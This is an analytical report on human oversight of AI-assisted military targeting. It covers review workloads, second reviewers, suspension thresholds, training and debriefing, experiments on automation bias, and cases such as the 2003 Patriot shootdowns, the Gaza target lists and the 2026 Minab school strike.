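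American commanders can also ask intelligence agencies to vet a target. The US Department of Defense recommends this for targets that staff could easily misidentify or that may have civilian uses, but advises against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. The commander still has the authority to attack even if an agency expresses serious doubts about the target.

Tired analysts may write "confirmed" after looking at the same screen again. A unit can make this harder by requiring them to enter the name and time of a second source, and by treating a blank entry as a failed identification. A supervisor can then check whether that source supports the identification.

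### The arithmetic of review time

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each needs one review.

| Time per review | Total review time per day | Reviewers on duty at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | About 14 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | About 3.5 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | One person, for less than a normal shift |

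Keeping 14 reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for breaks, illness or leave. One reviewer could handle all 1,000 by spending 20 seconds on each. Twenty seconds is enough to look at an image and read its label, but not to call a patrol or ask a lawyer. A later section covers the review times reported from Gaza.

Some forces already work at this scale or hope to. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Staff may have prepared many of those targets in advance, so the number does not show how long anyone spent on each. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125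 people on eight-hour shifts.

Forces also expect software to reduce the number of staff they need. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Suppose 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and only reviewed recommendations. Ten would be on duty at any time, and at 20 minutes per review they could handle 720 recommendations a day. If 1,000 arrived each day, the backlog would grow by 280 a day. The staff could keep up by cutting each review to about 14 minutes, and they could do so without a formal order.

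### Slowing the tempo

A tempo limit caps how many recommendations each person reviews in a given period, so that a higher volume doesn't shorten each review. For example, a commander could allow each reviewer three recommendations an hour and leave the rest unapproved until someone is free. The Center for War Studies recommends "tactical patience", which means accepting a slower pace than the system is capable of.

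A launcher may fire or drive away while it waits in the queue, which is a good reason to put urgent targets first but not to hurry every review. Under American doctrine, staff already estimate how long they have before they lose the chance to attack. They may have two minutes for a launcher preparing to fire, while an ammunition depot will probably still be there tomorrow. Ezekannagha makes a similar distinction in law. A crew answering enemy artillery fire may have to act on incomplete information, but a crew with more time is legally expected to check more.

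Tempo limits fail when staff mark every target urgent, which they learn to do if their commander praises them for the number they clear. The unit can review what happened to the targets marked urgent. If most were still in place six hours later, the staff were skipping checks they had time to do.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September US congressional hearing said human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene.

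### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is meant to catch errors the first one missed. This helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In this illustration, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| Review | Wrong recommendations that remain |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 70% | 30 |
| A second, independent reviewer, who catches 70% of those 30 | 9 |
| A second reviewer looking at the same screen, who catches 30% of those 30 | 21 |

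Adding a second reviewer can result in more missed errors. Suppose the first reviewer relaxes because a colleague will check the work, and catches only 50 of 100 errors. If the colleague looks at the same screen and catches 30% of the rest, 35 remain, compared with 30 if one careful person had worked alone.

Second reviews also take time and cause more genuine targets to be rejected. If the first reviewer approved all 900 correct recommendations and 30 wrong ones, the second would have 930 to examine. At 20 minutes each, this would require about 13 more reviewers on duty around the clock. If each reviewer instead wrongly rejected 5% of the genuine targets they examined, the pair would reject about 88 of the 900, compared with 45 for one reviewer.

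The Cove's article therefore suggests a second reviewer only above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm, or when the recommendation comes from an ally. It also recommends that units specify the second reviewer's rank and the longest delay allowed. A threshold saves time, but it can fail when the software is most mistaken. If the tool misses the houses beside the vehicle, its estimate of civilian harm will be too low to trigger a second review. Also reviewing a random sample of recommendations rated low-risk would catch some of these cases.

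To be independent, the second reviewer needs different evidence from the first and should record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. Rank can still influence the outcome, because a captain who knows that a colonel wants the target may find it easier to agree. It helps if the junior reviewer answers first, either reviewer can halt the strike, and anyone who overrules a refusal has to explain why in writing. The Cove's article ends with a reminder to Australian commanders: "You can say no." Junior officers will find this more reassuring if they have seen someone refuse without damaging their career.

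### When to stop using the system

Criteria for suspending use are meant to catch faults that affect many targets at once. A bad update might make the tool label tractors as launchers across a whole region. Each reviewer could reject a few tractors, approve a few others and never realise that something had changed.

The Center for War Studies recommends that a panel of military, legal and technical experts compare a system's results in use with its risk assessment, and that the force record its decision to keep using, pause or discontinue the system. The Center does not suggest a threshold for these decisions, and a panel that meets after an operation is too late to address a fault that appears during it.

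A unit could set its own threshold for suspending the tool. Suppose 10% of the tool's labels are normally wrong. Each day, staff check a random 20 against reliable reports and suspend the tool if five or more are wrong. The chance of suspending a normally working tool on a given day is about 4%. If an update raises the error rate to 30%, the chance of suspending the tool is about 76% on the first day and about 94% by the end of the second. With a lower threshold, staff would catch the fault sooner but suspend a normally working tool more often. These figures are also illustrative, and the method needs reports from the ground, which may be scarce behind enemy lines.

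The Cove's article proposes a milder measure, in which staff would flag a recommendation if it came from an ally, if the model's training data were of unknown origin or if engineers had recently updated the model. The flag would change the paperwork and could lead to a later review, but it would not stop the strike. It would have more effect on the decision if it also required a second source.

Suspending the software is hardest for a unit that has reduced its staff because of it. If 20 people do the work that once took 2,000, switching it off means giving up most of the targets, and a commander in the middle of a battle has strong reasons to call the errors tolerable. The unit should therefore agree beforehand on the level of error that requires suspension, and practise the slower method it will use instead. Any member of the cell should be able to stop the software, but only someone outside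 the cell should be able to restart it, after engineers have explained the fault.

### Training on limits and failure drills

Training on a system's limits is meant to prevent errors by users who do not know how it fails. A person who has seen the system work 500 times may never have seen it mistake a fuel truck for a launcher. The Center for War Studies recommends that training include ambiguous cases, outright failures and attacks such as hacking or jamming, and that users receive new training when the software changes.

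In a failure drill, an instructor might freeze the drone feed but leave the clock running, so that the crew sees an old picture with the current time. The crew has to notice that the feed is frozen, stop the strike and find another source. In another drill, a senior officer could press a junior one to approve a target with weak evidence. The junior officer practises refusing, which a lesson on using the interface would not cover. Instructors can also run seeded-error tests. The next section covers how many errors people catch in experiments.

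Militaries often field a system before the training for it is ready. In early 2026 the US Army was developing a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who would operate Maven. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said that Maven was reaching units so quickly that the Army had to deliver training as fast as it could. The Army described the course as hands-on practice to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster, and did not mention failure drills. Soldiers can probably learn the interface in eight hours, but they would have little time left to study how the system fails.

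Skills also fade after the training course. If the tool always finds the vehicle and proposes the weapon, analysts get little practice at either task and lose the knowledge to question its answers. Ezekannagha recommends recurring certification, with some training as often as weekly, and wants forces to keep people who can judge weapons and their effects for themselves. Regular sessions without the tool would maintain those skills and give the unit a tested fallback if it had to stop using the tool.

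### Debriefing that reaches developers

Debriefing is meant to prevent repeat errors. After a strike, the crew and analysts compare what the tool recommended with what they later learned. If the tool mistook a truck for a launcher, both the engineers who can correct the recogniser and the next crew on shift have to be told.

An ordinary damage assessment may not show whether the target was the right one. Under American doctrine, the initial assessment establishes whether the weapon hit the target and estimates the damage, so a direct hit on the wrong truck could pass as a success unless someone also checks what the vehicle was. NATO's assessments also include a way to track civilian casualties. Ezekannagha notes that the law of war imposes no general duty to assess damage after every attack, so a busy unit may skip the assessment.

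Developers also need to know which targets people refused. If engineers retrain the tool by treating every approval, even a hurried one, as proof that its label was right, the tool could become more confident about its mistakes and make worse recommendations. In the earlier illustration, 21 wrong recommendations remained after a reviewer looked at the same screen as a colleague. Those 21 would enter the training data as confirmed launchers. Engineers should use only labels that someone has confirmed by other means.

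The Center for War Studies recommends careful debriefing and a review of the feedback before anyone uses it to update a system. It also warns against applying lessons from one setting directly to another, since a correction that works in the desert could cause errors in woodland. For each AI-derived strike, The Cove's article proposes recording the model, its confidence and the evidence people checked, so that higher headquarters can look for patterns across units.

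Debriefings become a formality when crews expect blame or never hear what came of their reports. An exhausted crew may also write "no issues" to get to bed sooner. A short report within an hour and a fuller one after sleep would help. A deadline for developers to say what they changed, or why they changed nothing, would help too. Investigators still have to deal with serious misconduct, but a crew that reports an honest mistake should not be worse off than one that hides it.

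### Weapons that choose their own targets

The last human decision about an autonomous weapon is usually to launch it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that these weapons work only in the phase when forces carry out a mission, while decision-support systems can contribute to several phases. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns against relying on a supervisor to stop the weapon, who may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with it. It argues that the limits a commander sets on area, target type and duration can have more effect than a last-minute intervention.

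The procedures therefore have to deal with everything the weapon might attack during its flight:

- The analyst uses a source other than the weapon's sensor to find out which civilian vehicles use the valley and at what times.
- The legal adviser considers the most harmful attack that the settings would allow, as well as the one the commander hopes for.
- A second person independently works out the boundary, target type and end time, then compares them with the values in the weapon.
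- The commander limits how many munitions the crew may launch before it learns what the earlier ones hit.
- The crew stops launching after any unexplained strike, since it may be unable to recall munitions already in the air.

These checks can also become a formality. If the crew launches ten munitions with the same settings, the second person may copy the numbers from the previous form. Using blank forms and changing the checker make this less likely. Drills should include calling off a launch at the last moment, because the crew may have no later chance to act on its doubts.

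The evidence also gets older while the weapon flies. Suppose the analyst checks the road at 10:00, the crew launches at 10:20 and the munition searches for two hours. It could strike as late as 12:20, 140 minutes after the check. If school buses use the road at noon, a careful check at 10:00 will not protect them unless the analyst also looks at the timetable. The crew can shorten the search so that it ends before noon, and the approval should expire if the launch is late.

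## Experiments on people checking machine recommendations

The steps officers follow before a strike protect people only if reviewers reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones. Researchers measure how well people do this by mixing wrong advice with right advice, much as in a seeded-error test. Most participants have been students or members of the public, although two recent experiments used American military cadets.

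### Why more refusals can mean worse judgement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a machine's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable, leads to under-reliance.

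Suppose the launcher-finding tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three reviewers each go through all of them.

| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Suspicious | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Discerning | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The suspicious reviewer catches five more errors than the trusting one but also rejects 12 more genuine launchers. The discerning reviewer catches the most errors while rejecting only two more recommendations than the trusting reviewer. An inspector who looked only at rejection rates would rank the suspicious reviewer first.

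Psychologists separate ability from caution with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score 0. The trusting reviewer scores 1.28, the suspicious one 1.35 and the discerning one 2.49. The suspicious reviewer is hardly better than the trusting one at telling right advice from wrong, and mostly needs more convincing before agreeing. A commander might still prefer the suspicious reviewer, since a wrong strike can kill civilians and a missed launcher may be found again. But raising the software's threshold would also add caution, without relying on anyone's alertness.

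### Cadets and simulated targets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an officer using a targeting tool. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft they saw was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

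In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. For the wrong-advice rounds alone, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

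Kahn and colleagues think military and AI education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task beforehand, scoring 77% in practice, while the other group scored 52%, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove every difference in skill or motivation.

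The study also reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and treats this as algorithm aversion. Those figures probably overstate the aversion, because participants counted as following advice only if they switched answers. The total of 516 cadet rounds is close to the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), so it seems to include rounds in which cadets were already right and had no answer to change.

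The other cadet study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), had 62 US cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The share was almost the same for robot advisers (20 of 41) and human ones (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. The dilemma had no right answer, so the study measures the adviser's influence rather than the cadets' errors. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't rule out that some would have changed their answers on a second look without it.

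Participants deferred much more often in an earlier pair of experiments. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then decided again and chose whether to fire a missile.

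| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model real military target identification. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers never told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

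These results probably differ from the West Point ones partly because Holbrook's participants could verify less. They had to rely on a fading memory, and those who reversed had been less sure of their first answers (49% confident on average in the laboratory) than those who did not (66%). An officer looking at blurred footage of a vehicle under trees may be closer to their situation than to that of a cadet with a clear view of a wing. The percentages also have different bases, because Holbrook's team counted only cases of disagreement, while the West Point figures include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a cadet's own mistake.

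In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues, including one from Britain's defence research laboratory, asked 295 people online to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Each of the 80 faces came with guidance, which was wrong for 40 of them. On average, participants followed the guidance for 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. They could partly tell right guidance from wrong, but their overall accuracy (66%) was no better than the 67% that people had achieved without guidance in an earlier study. Labelling the guidance as AI or human made no significant difference.

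### Experts on their own tasks

Students and online volunteers have little reason to check machine recommendations carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine with bias also tested experts on such tasks, and they found much weaker bias than the other six.

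However, expertise does not reliably protect people from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller effect in X-ray reading, where accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points with incorrect feedback.

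People also often reject machine recommendations needlessly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with cyber-threat advice when it came from AI. A force that trains its reviewers only to distrust the software could therefore increase needless rejections.

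### Explanations

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered.

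With these explanations, participants who saw no confidence labels accepted right advice 91% of the time, compared with 85% without explanations, and rejected wrong advice 73% of the time, compared with 72%. Their d′, the overall measure of judgement, rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and they decided about a second faster. But they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though they could have found the software's error by comparing its graph with the map.

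That result matters for targeting because a human check is mainly meant to stop wrong strikes. If reviewers of the launcher tool responded the same way, explanations would help them attack more real launchers but do almost nothing to prevent a strike on the fuel truck.

Other studies differ on whether explanations help. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, includes studies in which explanations improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* says that people typically use automation more accurately, but cites some studies that found no benefit and one in which people became more inclined to agree and less accurate. According to research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce blind acceptance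 only when they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting, which is a plausible reason for the mixed results.

A related idea is to show the software's work step by step, which could suit AI agents that otherwise present only a final option. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this helped on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, but that it also led some people to reject good advice after they made their own mistakes at an intermediate step.

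### Uncertainty

Tatasciore's team also told about half the participants whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident for each mission. Its advice was right in 45 of every 50 missions labeled "highly" confident and 30 of every 50 labeled "somewhat" confident.

| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |

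People used the labels but did no better overall than the group without them. The lower label made them more cautious about good and bad advice alike, and the higher label made them less likely to notice mistakes the software made with high confidence. Most of the wrong advice they accepted still carried the lower label (roughly five cases per 100 missions, against two with the higher label), because the software was wrong much more often in those cases. This strengthens the case for requiring a second source when advice carries the lower label.

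*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Showing detailed reasoning and asking people to reflect on their own confidence both had little effect.

Showing people an AI's confidence can also change how hard they work. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. A force that requires human approval for every target cannot use that policy, so it needs another way to keep reviewers attentive to recommendations that nearly always look right.

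The West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Paying attention to test history is generally sensible, but it could not improve the cadets' answers here because the researchers made the advice right or wrong regardless of the description.

### A person's own judgement first

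A unit could ask the analyst to identify a vehicle before showing the software's label. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance, although people liked and trusted it less than designs that showed the advice immediately. The task was planning healthy meals, which differs greatly from targeting.

The military-themed experiments do not show whether answering before seeing advice reduces deference. The West Point, nine-country and drone-strike participants all answered first, but none of these studies included a group that saw the advice immediately. Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Committing to a judgement evidently does not stop people who are unsure of it from deferring, though they might have deferred even more without that step.

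A more drastic option is to show information without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar vehicle-selection task. Without recommendations, participants were slightly better at spotting when the displayed information was wrong (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). Removing the recommendation therefore reduced correct choices more than it improved error detection, at least with software that was right in 82.5% of missions.

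### Time and effort

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving reviewers more time. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers more often in harder rounds, but the difficulty came from both hidden features and time limits. In the drone-strike simulation, people could study the returning image for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed was gone, so they had nothing new to examine. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants took 17.8 seconds per correct decision with extra information and 14.2 seconds without it, but the information improved their accuracy only when they also had a recommendation. A tempo limit therefore probably helps only if reviewers can do something useful with the time, such as calling a patrol.

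The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A targeting interface would have the same problem if operators could accept a recommendation with one click but had to type a reason for every refusal. Designers could ask for a reason for both acceptances and refusals.

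Tired reviewers may not know that their judgement has worsened. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people looking for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection when people were alert. As people grew tired, their detection with cues did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. Asking tired analysts how sure they are may therefore be a weak safeguard.

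### Training on failures

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preparing 60 people for a fast simulated surveillance mission with an AI partner. One group read documentation, another practised with the AI, and a third had no preparation. The practice group worked out much of what the documents contained, experimented more and were more willing to take risks, but reported a weaker understanding of how the AI worked internally. The researchers recommend combining documents with practice. The study supports training as a way to understand a system, but does not show that trained people catch more wrong recommendations.

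The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI could have the opposite effect. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not measure the effect of a course, and switching was sometimes the right choice. Still, the results are a reason to test people after a short course before assuming it has made them more careful.

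Indirect evidence also supports letting trainees see the system fail. Kahn's team cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one also started with a system that seemed consistently accurate. Instructors could include failures starting in the first session, so that a run of successes does not set trainees' expectations. Seeing failures could also make trainees reject more good advice, so an evaluation would have to measure that as well as automation-bias errors.

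### Warnings

Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, but most of the reversals happened anyway. Every participant heard this warning, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the results might have been without it.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared how 52 participants reacted to advice with and without disclaimers. They generally trusted the advice either way, and some took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits. The study is small and measured trust in statements about finance, medicine and AI, so it is only weak evidence about officers. But it does not support the idea that a permanent notice on a targeting screen would make people check more.

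The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty to display a notice. It also warns that overseers could overcorrect and become biased against the machine's output.

### Making people answerable

The *International AI Safety Report* says that automation bias appears to vary in size and persistence with accountability, the task and the interface. The survey that found less bias among experts on their own tasks also suggests that some participants had no incentive to review recommendations properly. Neither finding isolates the effect of accountability, because experts also differ from online volunteers in knowledge. Pearson's participants received £5 whatever their score, and the vehicle-selection students could earn a bonus, but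 the tasks were too different for a useful comparison.

The effect of holding officers accountable may depend on which mistakes their superiors punish. An officer who expects an inquiry after every civilian death has a reason to reject doubtful targets, while one who expects a reprimand for each launcher that escapes has a reason to approve them. Officers seem more likely to become discerning reviewers if they must answer for the quality of their checks, including both kinds of mistake, than if they must answer for a single outcome.

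### Second reviewers and planted errors

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, notes that a flawed or deceptive AI can cause correlated errors across a group. This supports giving a second reviewer different evidence, but the study does not measure how many more errors that reviewer would catch.

The experiments above show that planted errors can be used to measure performance, but they don't show whether planting errors regularly keeps a crew alert. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes that future research measure the share of planted errors that people correct. An armed force could do this research itself by randomly assigning reviewers in an exercise to one of two procedures.

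Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose the current procedure catches 70% of errors and a new one might catch 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 290 planted errors:

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

If one recommendation in ten were wrong, each group would need about 2,900 recommendations. A tool that made 1,000 a day would supply both groups in six days. The trial would need more recommendations if only a few reviewers checked them, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

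### Which practices have experimental support

Official recommendations often rest on evidence other than experiments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence units to recommend changes to training, design and processes. Case studies can identify a plausible remedy, but they do not compare similar people with and without it.

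"Direct" in the table means an experiment tested the practice or something close to it, even if the result was mixed or unfavourable. "Indirect" means related findings are relevant to the practice. Experiments may exist on practices marked "Not reviewed here".

| Practice | Experimental evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explain recommendations | Direct, mixed | People often accept more right advice; gains in rejecting wrong advice are inconsistent |
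| Show the software's confidence | Direct, mixed | Better-judged reliance in one comparison, no overall gain in another |
| Show intermediate steps | Direct, mixed | Helps with misleading advice on hard tasks; can cause needless rejection |
| Record one's own judgement first | Direct, but from a non-military task | Less over-reliance; people like it less |
| Make corrections easy | Direct, but from a non-military task | People correct fewer errors when correction takes more effort |
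| Display warnings | Direct but small; unfavourable | People generally trusted advice despite disclaimers |
| Train people on a system's limits | Indirect | Training affects understanding; its effect on catching errors is unclear |
| Make people answerable | Indirect; direct tests not reviewed here | Bias appears to vary with accountability |
| Add time or limit the tempo | Indirect; direct tests not reviewed here | Time seems useful only when people can check something |
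| Add a second reviewer | Indirect; direct tests not reviewed here | Shared advice can produce shared errors |
| Run failure drills or regular seeded-error tests | Indirect; direct tests not reviewed here | People may over-rely more on a system that they have rarely seen fail |
| Set suspension thresholds, keep logs, hold debriefings | Not reviewed here | No result to grade |

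## How safeguards fared in recent military operations

In each of the five operations below, people had a formal role in the use of force. Their official powers varied, as does the quality of the public evidence about what they did.

| Case | People's role on paper | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003 | A crew could hold fire | Official inquiries |
| Target lists in Gaza, from 2023 | An analyst checked each target | Anonymous officers, whom the military contradicts |
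| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Lawyers reviewed targets and a senior commander approved them | Anonymous officials; satellite images and video |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Staff assessed intelligence before acting on it | Four anonymous sources |
| Autonomous drones in Ukraine, 2024 and 2026 | People chose the area or the type of target | A manufacturer's account; forensic work on one drone |

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

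On 23 March 2003, three days after the invasion of Iraq began, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

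Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The board judged that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on recognising false alarms, and were working without their full communications equipment. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

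Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). An officer saw what looked like a ballistic missile on the screen and told a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, in case it had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered an attack.

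A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Automatic fire made some sense against fast ballistic missiles, but it meant that an officer who wanted a few more seconds to check a doubtful track could start an attack by accident.

### Target lists in Gaza

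Israel has used several target-generating systems in Gaza, including Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommended sites to bomb, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the officers' description of the human role as a "rubber stamp".

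According to the officers, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The military then approved wide use of the lists. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Commanders should have used the result to decide how much checking the output still needed, but on this account they treated it as a reason to check less.

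The Israeli military told Abraham that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

The military and the officers disagree partly about what to call the software, but more importantly about what analysts did. Both accounts of the analysts' work could be accurate, because the military described a rule and the officers described how people followed it. Records of how long each review took and how many targets analysts rejected could settle the question, but the military has not released them. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that Israel and the United States both meet a human-in-the-loop requirement in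 name while arranging the work so that real control is unlikely. The officers' testimony supports that argument for Gaza, though six people's accounts cannot show what happened in every unit.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher totals. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

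On paper, the safeguards were extensive. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a three-star commander usually gives approval after the legal review. A named agency is responsible for keeping each entry in the target database current. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that reviewers would normally have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nobody has reported that the school strike was an exception, and human approval did not prevent it.

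Reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and reliance on AI, with the strongest evidence for outdated intelligence. The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had play areas and its own entrances. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and Central Command took the building's coordinates from that data. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is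 years late.

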